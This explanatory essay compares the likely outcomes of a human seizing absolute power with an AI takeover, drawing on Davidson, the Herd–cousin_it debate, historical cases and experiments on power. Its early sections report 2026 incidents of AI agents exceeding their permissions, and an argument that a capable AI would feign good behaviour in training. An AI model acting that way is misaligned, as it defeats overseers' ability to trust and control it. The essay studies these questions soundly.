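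Nobody has measured this correlation, and it need not be the same in humans and AIs. In humans it may be fairly high, because people who score high on the dark factor tend to be both callous and ready to break moral rules. Selection may also be much stricter for humans than in this example. If only one person in a thousand would seize absolute power given the chance, the human average falls to about −1.0, even with a correlation of 0.3.

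Davidson gives other reasons to fear a human more than an AI. People can be vengeful or sadistic, while an AI with strange goals would have no particular wish to hurt anyone. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid disastrous mistakes, such as mishandling threats from rivals, although a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too. But he also argues, much as Hadshar does, that even a ruler with dark traits would have less reason to treat others badly once he had everything he wanted.

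### Whether AI systems are still kinder than people

Davidson's essay, first published in January 2025, assumes that AI models are kinder than people. That premise has since been cast into doubt by several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own) acted without authorisation.

These incidents are direct evidence about whether AIs respect limits, which Davidson thinks mostly determines who seizes power. They make an AI takeover look more likely, but they are weaker evidence about how bad it would be. An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task puts the task ahead of the rules, but it might have no wish to harm people.

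A system like that could still be a terrible ruler. Davidson himself warned that developers would increasingly train AI on tasks that a computer scores automatically, which would reward drives such as making steady progress and leaving out anything the task doesn't need. If AI systems with such drives took over, he thought, they might use the future for something almost worthless from a human point of view. The conclusion of the numerical example depends on how good AI values are on average. If their mean is 0 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged, the average AI that seizes power scores about −1.1, and the average human is better again.

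### The case that a human would still be better

Several commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought a human takeover would be better in expectation. Some rejected the idea that kind behaviour in training is evidence of kind values. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever it wanted, because good behaviour earns reward and keeps its options open. On this view, the AI's values are close to random from a human standpoint, and a takeover should change our expectations about them very little. Davidson's conclusion would then hold only if alignment is easy.

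Another commenter argued that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, whereas an AI with unintended goals could easily cause human extinction as a side effect. Most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, whether love, admiration or fear, so even a very selfish ruler would probably keep some of them around. An opponent replied that conquerors have spared people partly because they needed them, and that a ruler who did not need people might prefer the company of AI systems designed to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human.

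Some commenters also thought that a human takeover would be easier to recover from. A human ruler can die or change his mind, and he can come to care about the same range of things as other people. Davidson answered that such a ruler would ask his superintelligent AI how to secure his power. This is a strong reply to the hope that the regime would collapse, but a ruler whose power was secure could still change his mind.

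The worst human rulers are a problem for this position. One commenter said that extinction caused by AI could be preferable to rule by people willing to inflict severe suffering. On the scale where extinction is 0, a sadist with unbounded power could produce a future far below 0, while an AI indifferent to people might leave one close to 0. A human takeover could therefore be better than an AI takeover in most cases but worse on average, if a few rulers were cruel enough.

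## Whether power makes its holder worse or better

Holding power may change a ruler's values. The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". If that is right, choosing a decent person as ruler would not help for long. But the rulers Acton could study were all insecure. Fear and rivalry may have made them worse, and a ruler with nothing to fear might improve.

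Power may corrupt a person by changing what he wants, or only by letting him act on wishes he already had. A man who starts bullying his colleagues after a promotion might have become crueller, or he might have stopped worrying that they would retaliate. If power only removes restraints, a ruler's original character limits how badly he can behave, but if it changes him, he could keep getting worse over a life of thousands of years.

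### The debate between Herd and cousin_it

In 2026, the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd debated the question with a writer known as cousin_it on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. They exchanged statements in private, and each revised his own to strengthen it against the other's. They repeated this for about ten rounds over roughly a month, until both agreed to stop, and then published the final pair. They still disagreed, although Herd said afterwards that they had partly been making separate points. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligent AI that obeys one person.

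Cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse as the gap in power between them widens, and that little else about the ruler's situation matters. His main example is Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. An all-powerful ruler would not need to exploit anyone's labour, but cousin_it does not find this reassuring, since the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour either. A ruler with resources to spare might prefer to create new creatures that please him more than existing people do. If he did want to help everyone, he might impose his religion or ideology on them. He would probably choose an AI that agreed with him, and could gradually come to see other people as less important or less real.

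Herd accepts that competition for power has made people worse, but he argues that secure power would make them better. He says that people's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances, and that most people behave well when they are safe and comfortable. Someone with secure power and a loyal ASI would, in his view, be safer than anyone has ever been, and so would have little use for the instincts to defend himself and outdo rivals. Herd also thinks character changes more over a lifetime than we usually assume, so this person would in time become better and not just act better. He expects this of anyone who is "basically good", meaning anyone whose goodwill towards others outweighs his ill will. He thinks that describes the vast majority of humanity, including most people whom psychologists would call psychopaths.

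Herd gives a 90–99% chance that the outcome would be good to very good if one powerful person controlled ASI for as long as they liked, and a 1–10% chance that it would be horrible because the person was extremely sadistic or lacked empathy. These are personal estimates that he did not derive from data or a model, and he stresses that he is very uncertain. He counts an outcome as good if the people living in it would approve of it, as would many of the most thoughtful people alive today. A future could be good in this sense and still lose most of the value that Moorhouse and MacAskill think is achievable.

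Even if we accept the estimates, we can't tell from them whether the gamble is a good one. Suppose a good outcome is worth 0.5 on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale and a horrible one is worth −10. With a 1% chance of the horrible outcome, the average is 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 10, or about 0.4. With a 10% chance, it is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.55, which is worse than extinction.

### What the historical cases show

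Leopold II is a useful test because he ruled two countries at once, so a difference in character cannot explain why he treated them differently. In Belgium he was a constitutional king who could do little without ministers and parliament. During his reign Belgium restricted child labour and, after a general strike in 1893, gave every adult man at least one vote. In the Congo Free State, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, he ruled by decree. His agents forced villagers to collect wild rubber and took hostages to make them meet their quotas. Soldiers cut off hands to prove they had not wasted bullets. Estimates of the population loss range from about one million to ten million, and there is no census from which to calculate a more precise figure.

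This fits cousin_it's claim, but Leopold's power was not the only thing that differed between Belgium and the Congo. Leopold never set foot in the Congo, his contemporaries thought of Africans as inferior, and Belgium had no rubber. Herd argues that Leopold wanted the rubber. The timing supports this, because the colony was close to bankruptcy around 1890 and the worst violence came later, when demand for rubber tyres had taken off. However, the violence continued after rubber had made the colony very profitable, and Leopold spent much of the money on monuments and grand buildings, so he still wanted more when he was no longer desperate. A ruler whose machines could build any number of monuments would not need forced labour. We can therefore conclude from this case that Leopold cared almost nothing for the Congolese, but not what he would have done to them if he had gained nothing by it.

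Herd's main example is the last period of serfdom in Russia, which he says he knows about only from asking AI models. He believes the nobles were mostly selfish and seldom sadistic, and that they squeezed their serfs hardest when they faced financial ruin. Historians' work broadly supports this. In *Unfree Labor* (1987), Peter Kolchin describes many owners as absentees who left their estates to stewards and took little interest in the people living there. Steven Hoch's study of one large estate, *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986), found that its serfs ate well by the standards of the time, but that flogging was routine. Owners were short of money, and by 1859 they had mortgaged about two-thirds of their serfs.

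But the system also let the few sadistic owners do as they liked. In 1768 a court found the noblewoman Darya Saltykova guilty of killing 38 of her serfs. Serfs had complained about her for years before the authorities acted. During the investigation, Catherine the Great banned serfs from petitioning her against their owners. Most owners were nothing like Saltykova, which is Herd's point, but serfs who belonged to someone like her had almost nowhere to turn. If a single ruler were like her, everyone would be in that position.

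Herd also argues that dictators have killed more people through ignorance and incompetence than through malice, and that an honest ASI would correct both. He mentions the 1959 meat campaign in the Soviet region of Ryazan, where the Communist Party chief, Aleksei Larionov, promised to triple meat deliveries to the state in a single year. Officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, taking animals from private owners and buying meat in other regions. Deliveries collapsed the next year, and Larionov died in 1960, apparently by suicide.

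Larionov certainly misled his superiors, but Khrushchev had announced that the Soviet Union would soon overtake America in meat production and was eager to believe anyone who promised to help. Mao's famine is a graver case. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, and Mao dismissed him and pressed on. So rulers have sometimes been ignorant because they punished people who informed them, and a better adviser helps only if the ruler is willing to listen.

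Cousin_it cites India as an example of what happens when people gain power over their own government. He says that regular famines killed many millions under British rule and stopped at once after independence. That is mostly right. The famine of 1876–78 killed more than five million people, and the Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million. Nothing on that scale has happened since independence in 1947. But famines had already become rarer after about 1908, thanks partly to railways and official rules for famine relief, and the Bengal famine was a wartime exception. Some hunger deaths also continued after independence. The demographer Tim Dyson estimated that drought in Maharashtra caused about 130,000 extra deaths in the early 1970s.

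The economist Amartya Sen credits elections and a free press for independent India's success in preventing famine, because a government that lets people starve risks criticism in the newspapers and defeat at the polls. China, which was also free of foreign rule, had the deadliest famine in history between 1959 and 1961. India's record is therefore good evidence that checks on rulers protect people, but weaker evidence about how power changes a ruler's character. Indian voters could not dismiss British officials, and officials with that kind of security were neglectful more often than cruel. But relief cost money, an expense that an absolute ruler with machines would hardly notice.

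### Why rulers have looked after their subjects

Two well-known theories of why rulers terrorise or serve people fit Hadshar's observation that a secure ruler would lose reasons to do either. The economist Mancur Olson proposed one of them in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which treats a king as a stationary bandit. A roving bandit takes everything from a village and moves on, but a stationary bandit, who robs the same village every year, does better by taking only part of what people produce, so that they have a reason to go on producing, and by keeping other bandits away.

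Suppose a village produces 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxes it, and output falls to 100 × (1 − *t*) when the ruler takes a share *t*. His revenue is 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*), which is highest when *t* is one half. The village then produces 50 sacks and he takes 25. At that rate, he will spend one sack on an irrigation ditch that raises output by three, because he gets back one and a half. He will not spend one sack on a ditch that raises output by only one and a half, because he would get back three quarters of a sack, even though the village as a whole would gain.

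The ruler must also expect to stay in power. Suppose he can either take 25 sacks a year or seize the whole harvest of 50, after which the villagers give up farming. Seizing everything gets him more only if he would have held power for less than two years. This is why Olson thought insecure autocrats behave like roving bandits. To that extent, the theory supports Herd, since a ruler with a secure future has the most reason to be patient.

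But the bandit is patient because he needs the grain. If machines produced a million sacks for him and the villagers still produced 50, he would gain almost nothing by robbing or protecting them. And if his machines could grow 100 sacks on the villagers' land, he would gain 75 by evicting them. Something close to this happened to many Native Americans. The United States wanted their land and had little use for their labour, and in the 1830s it drove tens of thousands of them west of the Mississippi, and thousands died.

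The other explanation is *selectorate theory*, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in who rules. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. The ruler can reward supporters with private benefits that only they receive, such as cash and estates, or with public goods that everyone gets, such as clean water.

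Whether private payments or public goods are the cheaper reward depends on the size of the coalition. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 coins, and spending them on clean water would be worth one coin to every inhabitant. If he needs ten generals, he can give each of them 100 coins, which they will prefer to the water. If he needs 10,000 voters, the same money comes to a tenth of a coin each, and they will prefer the water. In this example, he switches to public goods once he needs more than 1,000 people. A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate makes things worse, because supporters know that a new ruler could easily replace them. They therefore stay loyal for less, and the ruler can keep more for himself.

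Bueno de Mesquita applied the theory to Leopold in a 2007 article. The king's position depended on a fairly large coalition in Belgium, but on a small number of agents and soldiers in the Congo. To test whether racism could explain the difference in how Leopold ruled the two countries, Bueno de Mesquita looked at Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, also relied on a small coalition, and also plundered the country. According to *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020), average income fell by at least half during Mobutu's rule from 1965 to 1997, while he amassed around $5 billion.

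A ruler with an obedient army of machines needs no coalition, so under selectorate theory he has no political reason to provide public goods or pay off cronies. In a related model by the economists Besley and Kudamatsu, which Rizio and Skali summarise, autocrats deliver growth when an elite is strong enough to remove them for failing, but they lose that incentive if they entrench themselves.

Both theories predict that a secure ruler would treat people according to what he happens to want, rather than out of need or fear, but neither predicts that he would be cruel. Herd draws the same conclusion and is optimistic because he thinks most people want good things for others. But much of the decent government people have experienced is evidence of what rulers had to do, so we should not count it as evidence of what they would choose.

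### How much rulers change economic growth

Economic growth is one of the few outcomes that researchers can compare across hundreds of rulers. But growth also affects who stays in power, which makes it hard to tell how much a leader affected growth. Coups are less likely when growth is good, as *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession.

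Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office, since a heart attack or plane crash has little to do with the state of the economy. According to a Kellogg Insight article about their work, also titled *Do Leaders Matter?*, they had data on 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these leaders, 65 died in office of natural causes and another 12 in accidents. Growth shifted after such deaths by more than chance would explain, most strongly in autocracies where the leader faced few constraints. Jones and Olken estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, a large effect. However, the number of deaths is small, and the method shows that leaders affect growth but not whether autocrats tend to raise or lower it. *Leader Value Added* interprets the results as showing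 effects in both directions.

Rizio and Skali examined whether autocrats more often help or harm economic growth, using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They counted any leader of a country that was not a full democracy as an autocrat. For each autocrat, they tested whether growth during his time in office was significantly above or below the average for all countries and years. If autocrats made no difference, about 2.5% would have significantly high growth by chance, and about 2.5% would have significantly low growth. They found significantly high growth under 3.3% of autocrats, which is not reliably different from chance, but significantly low growth under 6.8%.

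The few autocrats with high growth may not deserve the credit either. Rizio and Skali compared growth before and after they took office and found no clear change, so these autocrats seem to have taken over economies that were already doing well. Growth did fall after the autocrats with low growth took office. These findings seriously weaken the popular idea of the benevolent autocrat who makes his country rich, and suggest that unconstrained rulers can damage an economy more easily than they can improve it.

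All of these autocrats held contested power, and most of them depended on other people's work. Growth is also a poor measure of kindness, because a selfish ruler who owns much of the economy may promote growth to enrich himself. And if superintelligent AI ran the economy, a ruler's incompetence might matter much less. The studies are therefore a reason to doubt claims that past strongmen were good for their countries, but they are weak evidence about whether secure power would improve or corrupt someone.

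### Experiments with real power

Researchers can separate the effect of power from the character of people who seek it by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with business students at a Swiss university and real money. In the first of two experiments, they randomly chose 162 of 478 participants as leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money between himself and his followers, who had no say. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could make their shares equal by giving up 10 points so that the follower gained 20. He could also make an antisocial choice, taking 50 extra points at a cost of 60 to the follower, which reduced the group's total.

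The experimenters varied power in two ways. Leaders had either one follower or three, and either the three options above or a fourth as well, which gave the leader 150 extra points and the followers 180 fewer. With one follower and three options, the estimated chance that a leader would choose an antisocial option was 39%. It rose to 61% when only the number of followers increased, and to 59% when only the fourth option was added. Leaders with three followers and the fourth option chose an antisocial option 78% of the time.

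The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions, in three stages of five. Beforehand, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the antisocial option. All the leaders started with one follower. In the second stage, 72 leaders chosen at random got two more followers, and in the third they could also choose the very antisocial option. Among leaders who had not endorsed antisocial choices beforehand, 81% of those who gained power made at least one antisocial choice in the last two stages, compared with 53% of the others. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but extra power affected them just as much. The effect was largest in leaders with high testosterone, though that finding comes from one fairly small sample.

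Of these experiments, this one comes closest to secure power, because the leaders were anonymous and their followers could not punish or replace them. All the leaders were equally secure, but those whose power stayed the same became neither better nor worse over the 15 decisions, while those who gained more scope for selfishness used it. Herd's theory gives no reason to expect that difference, although a laboratory session is far too short to test a claim about centuries.

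The results may also have less to do with corruption than the paper's title suggests. A leader who refuses to harm someone for 50 points but agrees for 150 may have had the same values all along and met a bigger temptation. Having more followers also spread the loss. The total stayed at 60 points, so each of three followers lost only 20, and a leader might have felt that he was hurting nobody very much. That would be worrying, because a ruler of billions could nearly always spread the harm from his wishes thinly. But these leaders were students who wanted the money, and a ruler who already had everything would gain little by taking more.

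*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) provides some of the best support for Herd. In five experiments, most leaders acted in their group's interest. But when their position was unstable, leaders with a strong desire to dominate others put their own power first. They withheld useful information from the group and kept its most skilled members from having influence. This fits Herd's claim that the harm comes from power being contested, since a secure ruler would have no such reason to hold talented people back. The selfish behaviour also disappeared when the group competed with a rival group. A ruler of the whole world would have no outside rival, so although he would not fear losing power, he would also lack that restraint.

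### How reliable the wider research is

Most experiments on power do not give participants any actual power. In a common method called *priming*, participants write about a time when they had power over someone, and researchers then look for changes in their behaviour. Priming research in general has a poor replication record. In 52 close replications of social-priming experiments, independent teams found no significant effects in the original direction.

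Some findings about feelings of power have also failed to replicate. In 2010, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that, in a study of 42 people, expansive "power poses" raised testosterone and risk-taking. When Ranehill and colleagues tried this with 200 people in 2015, the poses made people feel more powerful but changed neither their hormones nor their behaviour. Burgmer and Englich found that feeling powerful improved golf putting, but later experiments with 603 people, including two direct replications, found little or no effect on performance. Writing about power may still have more effect than the subtle cues in many priming studies, since people notice what they are writing about, but claims about absolute rulers should not rest on studies that use it.

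*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others. The effect depended heavily on whether other people could see what participants did. In public, participants who felt powerful were more helpful, by 0.75 standard deviations. In private they seemed to be less helpful, by 0.37, but the margin of error just includes zero. These two figures need some caution because they come from only 10 and 13 results, and because the paper's data table lists several effects as negative beside confidence intervals that are entirely positive.

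Power looks worse in studies of cheating and other misconduct. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved more unethically, while people with more status, meaning respect from others, behaved less unethically. But *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power increased helping more than status did when helping could not improve the helper's standing. Where such studies compare people who already have power with people who don't, the differences may partly reflect what kind of person gets promoted.

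A more consistent finding is that power makes people less inhibited. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants. People with power paid more attention to rewards, felt better and acted more freely. They also paid less attention to threats, but this effect was smaller. Whether this makes people behave less morally may depend on what they are already thinking. In two experiments that SPSP describes, researchers first got participants to think favourable or unfavourable thoughts about cheating. Power then increased cheating among those with favourable thoughts and reduced it among the others, apparently because it made people more confident in those thoughts.

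If power mainly strengthens the inclinations people already have, Acton and Herd are both partly right, because a kind person would act more kindly with power and a cruel person more cruelly. Herd doesn't expect a truly horrible ruler to improve. But his optimism then depends on the ruler's starting character, and the way people gain power probably selects for worse characters than average. The most important part of Herd's theory is that people's inclinations would themselves improve after decades without fear, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test that.

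### Safe people still want admiration

A commenter on the debate objected that many people are already almost completely safe and well fed, but still worry constantly about what others think of them. An all-powerful ruler with no physical threats to fear could still feel humiliated by a joke, and he might try to control what people say and believe so that they keep thinking well of him.

Herd calls this a good point, but replies that fear of a bad reputation is much milder than a ruler's fear that a rebel will torture them and their family to death. He also thinks vanity could help, because the easiest way to become popular is to give people what they want, though people might have to put up with a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour. In his view, most people would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both are equally easy.

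There is some evidence for this. In the studies that Zhu and colleagues collected, powerful participants were most generous when others could see them, as we would expect if they wanted approval. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that richer people, who have more security than most, are also more generous and cooperative than poorer people. But the difference is small, and rich people still live among others who can shame, sue or avoid them.

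Dictators have often pursued admiration without doing much to deserve it. Jean-Bédel Bokassa, ruler of the Central African Republic, crowned himself emperor in 1977. Rizio and Skali cite an estimate that the ceremony cost the state about $30 million. Saparmurat Niyazov of Turkmenistan renamed January after himself and April after his mother. Such rulers were not secure, and they meant some of the display to discourage rivals, so we cannot be sure how much of it a secure ruler would want.

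Wealth also can't satisfy a desire for status the way it satisfies hunger. Status is relative, so even with unlimited resources, only one person could hold the highest rank. A ruler who wants to stand above everyone else can do so by pushing them down as well as by doing something admirable, and he may be especially hostile to people whose talent or moral courage makes him look small.

A ruler with advanced enough technology could also make people admire him by altering their minds. Herd expects this to hold little appeal, since praise means less when people have no choice about giving it. He adds that the change need not be very harmful in itself. Anyone who thinks people have a right to form their own opinions will disagree, and those whose minds had been altered would be unable to object.

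## Whether reflection and good advice would correct a ruler's values

A ruler who starts with poor values might not keep them. He would have more time to think than any philosopher has had, and he could consult an AI that reasons better than any human. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a surprising number of readers of early drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future this way.

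The hopeful argument has five premises:

1. The ruler keeps thinking about what to value for as long as it takes.
2. His adviser is honest with him and is brilliant at moral reasoning.
3. He wants to do what is best, even if that turns out to be something he doesn't care about now.
4. Thinking it through leads him to the right answer.
5. He acts on that answer.

The argument succeeds only if all five hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33% (0.8⁵).

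### Wanting what is good, whatever it turns out to be

Philosophers distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. Someone motivated *de re* ("of the thing") wants particular things that she believes are good, while someone motivated *de dicto* ("of what is said") wants to do whatever is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Alice, who helps the poor and believes this is the best thing to do. If she is motivated only *de re*, she will carry on even after learning that something else would be better. If she is motivated *de dicto*, she will switch, and she also has a reason to find out whether she is wrong.

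The argument that reflection and good advice would correct a ruler's values depends on his being willing to question them. A ruler who sincerely wants to end hunger and spread his faith would ask his adviser how to do those things, and even a brilliant answer would not change what he wants.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that few people are much interested in discovering what is good and pursuing it. Their example is someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of reflection, this person might no longer be able to justify caring more about their partner than about a stranger, but few people would put the present back for that reason. Others might agree to reflect only if doing so could not change their religion or their loyalty to their own group. Similarly, politicians already appoint advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out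 rather than whether it is mistaken.

This is evidence about busy people with ordinary lives, and a ruler with centuries to fill might become more curious. But a commenter on Herd's debate with cousin_it doubted that leisure has this effect. The commenter argued that people who took up the hard work of improving themselves often did so because they were unhappy and could no longer distract themselves, and that a ruler with a superintelligent AI would never run out of distractions. The commenter also imagined a three-year-old with absolute power, who gets everything he asks for and whose mind matures only if he asks for that too. The child would probably not grow into the best version of himself, and an adult ruler might not either.

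Herd finds it hard to believe that anyone would choose a dull or foolish future and never change their mind. Even if the chance of serious reflection in any given century were small, a ruler with unlimited time would eventually reflect, unless he first closed the subject permanently. He could do this by, for example, having his machines keep all such questions from him. Suppose that in each century there is a 1% chance that he begins to reflect seriously and a 3% chance that he closes the subject. With unlimited time, the chance that reflection comes first is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Unlimited time makes it almost certain that one of the two will happen, but it doesn't improve the odds of reflection relative to closing the subject.

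### Why reflection may drive views apart

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are good largely because these things are useful for almost any purpose. This agreement therefore may not mean that more thought would bring their values closer together. Hedonists think wellbeing consists of pleasure, while preference theorists think it consists of getting what you want, and both would cure malaria. But a ruler with unbounded power would soon run out of improvements that both sides want. With much more advanced technology, hedonists might aim for a state of uniform bliss in which people had hardly any desires left, and preference theorists would see little value in it.

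Some of the agreement also comes from outside pressure. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government put the church under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Nobody could put an unchecked ruler under pressure like that.

Most people have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. After ten metres the walkers are still close together, but after a hundred miles they are far apart.

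In a simple model, each step of reflection moves a person's view one metre to the left or right at random. After *n* steps, two people who started together will typically be about √(2*n*) metres apart, which is 14 metres after 100 steps and 1.4 kilometres after a million. If good arguments also pull both of them towards the same point, so that each step closes 1% of the remaining distance, the variance *v* of each person's position settles where *v* = 0.99²*v* + 1, which gives *v* ≈ 50. The typical gap between them then stops growing at √(2*v*), or about 10 metres. Even a weak pull limits the gap however long they reflect, so the dispute is about whether such a pull exists and how precise it is.

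Correcting mistakes would bring people's views somewhat closer together. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a superintelligent adviser could settle that. But people who start from different intuitions can reason without error and still reach different conclusions. If only a very narrow range of futures would be mostly great, even a small error in a ruler's values may be enough to prevent one.

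Past moral progress is weak evidence that reflection and good advice would strongly pull a ruler toward better values. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and come to accept democracy and the equality of women, but the same history shaped our own values, so naturally we approve of where it led. Liberal values may have spread because industrial societies that held them did well economically, or because particular countries won particular wars. Neither explanation gives reason to expect the trend to continue under an all-powerful ruler. Progress has also been uneven. There were no factory farms in 1900, but by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

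### If there are moral truths, and if there are none

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument against convergence is meant to show that we shouldn't count on reflection whether moral realism or antirealism is true. *Moral realists* believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, and *antirealists* deny this.

If moral realism is true, there are moral truths for a ruler to discover, and people who reflect well are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But those truths may not resemble anything people already want. They might strike most people as weird or even alien, so a ruler who discovered them might not act on them.

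Whether a ruler would act on the moral truth depends partly on how moral beliefs motivate people. According to *internalism*, believing that something is wrong necessarily makes a person at least somewhat averse to it. A ruler who doesn't want his plans disturbed would then have a reason to avoid learning the truth, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. A superintelligent adviser would make the truth easier to avoid, because it could warn him that he wouldn't like the conclusion. According to *externalism*, a person can believe that something is wrong without becoming any less inclined to do it. The ruler might then accept the truth and carry on as before, like someone who agrees that he ought to give more to charity but still doesn't.

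A ruler's adviser might fail to persuade him in an afternoon with an argument that he would accept after millions of years of reflection and with a much better mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the adviser's task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

If antirealism is true, there are no independent moral facts for the ruler to be wrong about. On the simplest version of *subjectivism*, one outcome is better than another, relative to a person, if and only if that person prefers it. The ruler's present preferences are then already correct by his own standard, so reflection has nothing to correct. The outcomes he prefers are still worse relative to anyone who prefers different ones.

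More sophisticated subjectivists say that what is good for a person to pursue depends on what an idealised version of that person would want, for example after learning all the facts and removing contradictions. On this view, a ruler can be mistaken about what is good. But there is no obvious reason why different people's idealised selves would want the same things. A subjectivist could claim that there is one objectively correct way to idealise everyone, but that would rely on the kind of objective standard that subjectivists doubt.

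The agreement would also have to be extremely detailed. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that no human has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that expecting shared human preferences to settle all this is like expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

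Agreement between people matters even when only one of them rules, because it would make the choice of ruler less important. If all careful thinkers reach the same values, a decent future does not depend much on who wins. Otherwise, the future depends on the ruler's starting intuitions and on how he chooses to reflect.

The realist half of the dilemma is weaker than the antirealist half because it relies on a guess that the moral truth would seem alien. A realist could reply that people recognise value directly, for example because having a truly good experience inclines anyone to believe that it is good. Beings who started with very different values could then come to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this view has some merit but that nobody should be confident in it. Even if it is true, humans might be unable to have the best experiences without ceasing to be human.

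Many people think humans would agree with one another after reflection, but aliens and AI systems would not agree with them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether humans are similar enough at heart for this. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this middle position less plausible than either very broad agreement or almost none. Human nature doesn't seem specific enough to determine one precise set of values, so if humans did all agree, the cause would probably be something that could also persuade other kinds of mind.

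### Herd's prediction

Herd expects most people to reach roughly the same values after long reflection, though he does not rely on moral truths to argue this. He predicts that they would settle on something like libertarian utilitarianism, which would give great weight to everyone's freedom and wellbeing. He expects that they would still favour themselves and keep a large share of resources for their own projects. He thinks most humans have motives that would lead them to this outcome once they worked out what those motives imply.

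A commenter on the debate thought Herd was projecting his own values onto other people. The commenter pointed out that most people care much less about coherence than about many other things. To the commenter, Herd's confidence that a ruler would eventually want something more interesting seemed like a Christian's confidence that nobody could live forever without trying to worship God. Herd's prediction is suspiciously close to views popular among the people he talks to, though this does not prove him wrong. A devout ruler with a loyal adviser might spend centuries making his theology more consistent without ever doubting its starting point.

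Herd answered that his optimism does not require anyone to change their values, because a ruler who cares about others even slightly more than he wants them to suffer can tell his AI to make their lives better. This claim is more plausible than the prediction about libertarian utilitarianism because it requires only ordinary goodwill, but it supports a less ambitious conclusion. A ruler with goodwill might give people comfortable lives, but goodwill alone would not be enough for him to work out what to do with distant galaxies, or whether the digital minds working for him have interests of their own. Herd himself lists failing to recognise that AI systems can be sentient among the mistakes a basically good ruler could make and never correct.

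### Choosing how to reflect

Even a ruler who sincerely wanted to improve his values would have to decide how. He could read certain books before others, make himself more intelligent, or set up a parliament of simulated advisers to argue on his behalf. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will eventually be able to run billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years in a different way. If the simulations disagreed, the ruler would have to choose which to believe.

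In 2021, Carlsmith examined the view that what you should value depends on what an ideal version of you would value. Some ways of changing your values, such as brainwashing or a blow to the head, clearly don't produce an ideal version of you. But it is hard to say what separates these from real insight if there is no independent moral truth to check the results against. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards.

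One approach is to look for a reflection procedure that is best for everybody, such as learning all the relevant facts. This would correct some mistakes. For example, someone who looks after a robot dog because he thinks it is conscious would stop if he learned that it isn't. But a person who knew every fact would still have to decide how to resolve a conflict between two things he wants for their own sake, and when to give up a strong intuition for a simpler theory. The order in which he learned the facts might also affect which values he ended up with.

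Another way to choose a procedure for reflection is to use whatever procedure the person already trusts. This makes his present opinions about how to reflect immune to correction, even though they may be no better than his other opinions. Some people would choose procedures that fixed their beliefs early and kept them from learning much. A ruler might trust only reflection that began from his grandfather's sayings.

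The ruler could instead use the procedure his ideal self would choose, but he would first need a procedure to find out who his ideal self is. Many procedures would also lead him to approve of whichever one he had used. Someone brainwashed into fanaticism, for example, would be grateful for the brainwashing.

Carlsmith also doubts that we would recognise our ideal selves. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It can explain why this is good only by saying that it is something like happiness, and it insists that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith does not know whether to trust it. A ruler in his position who refused might lose something of enormous value, but one who obeyed might replace everything that anyone now cares about with something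 worthless. It is not clear that a ruler would be wise to follow advice he could not understand, though MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that he would ignore it.

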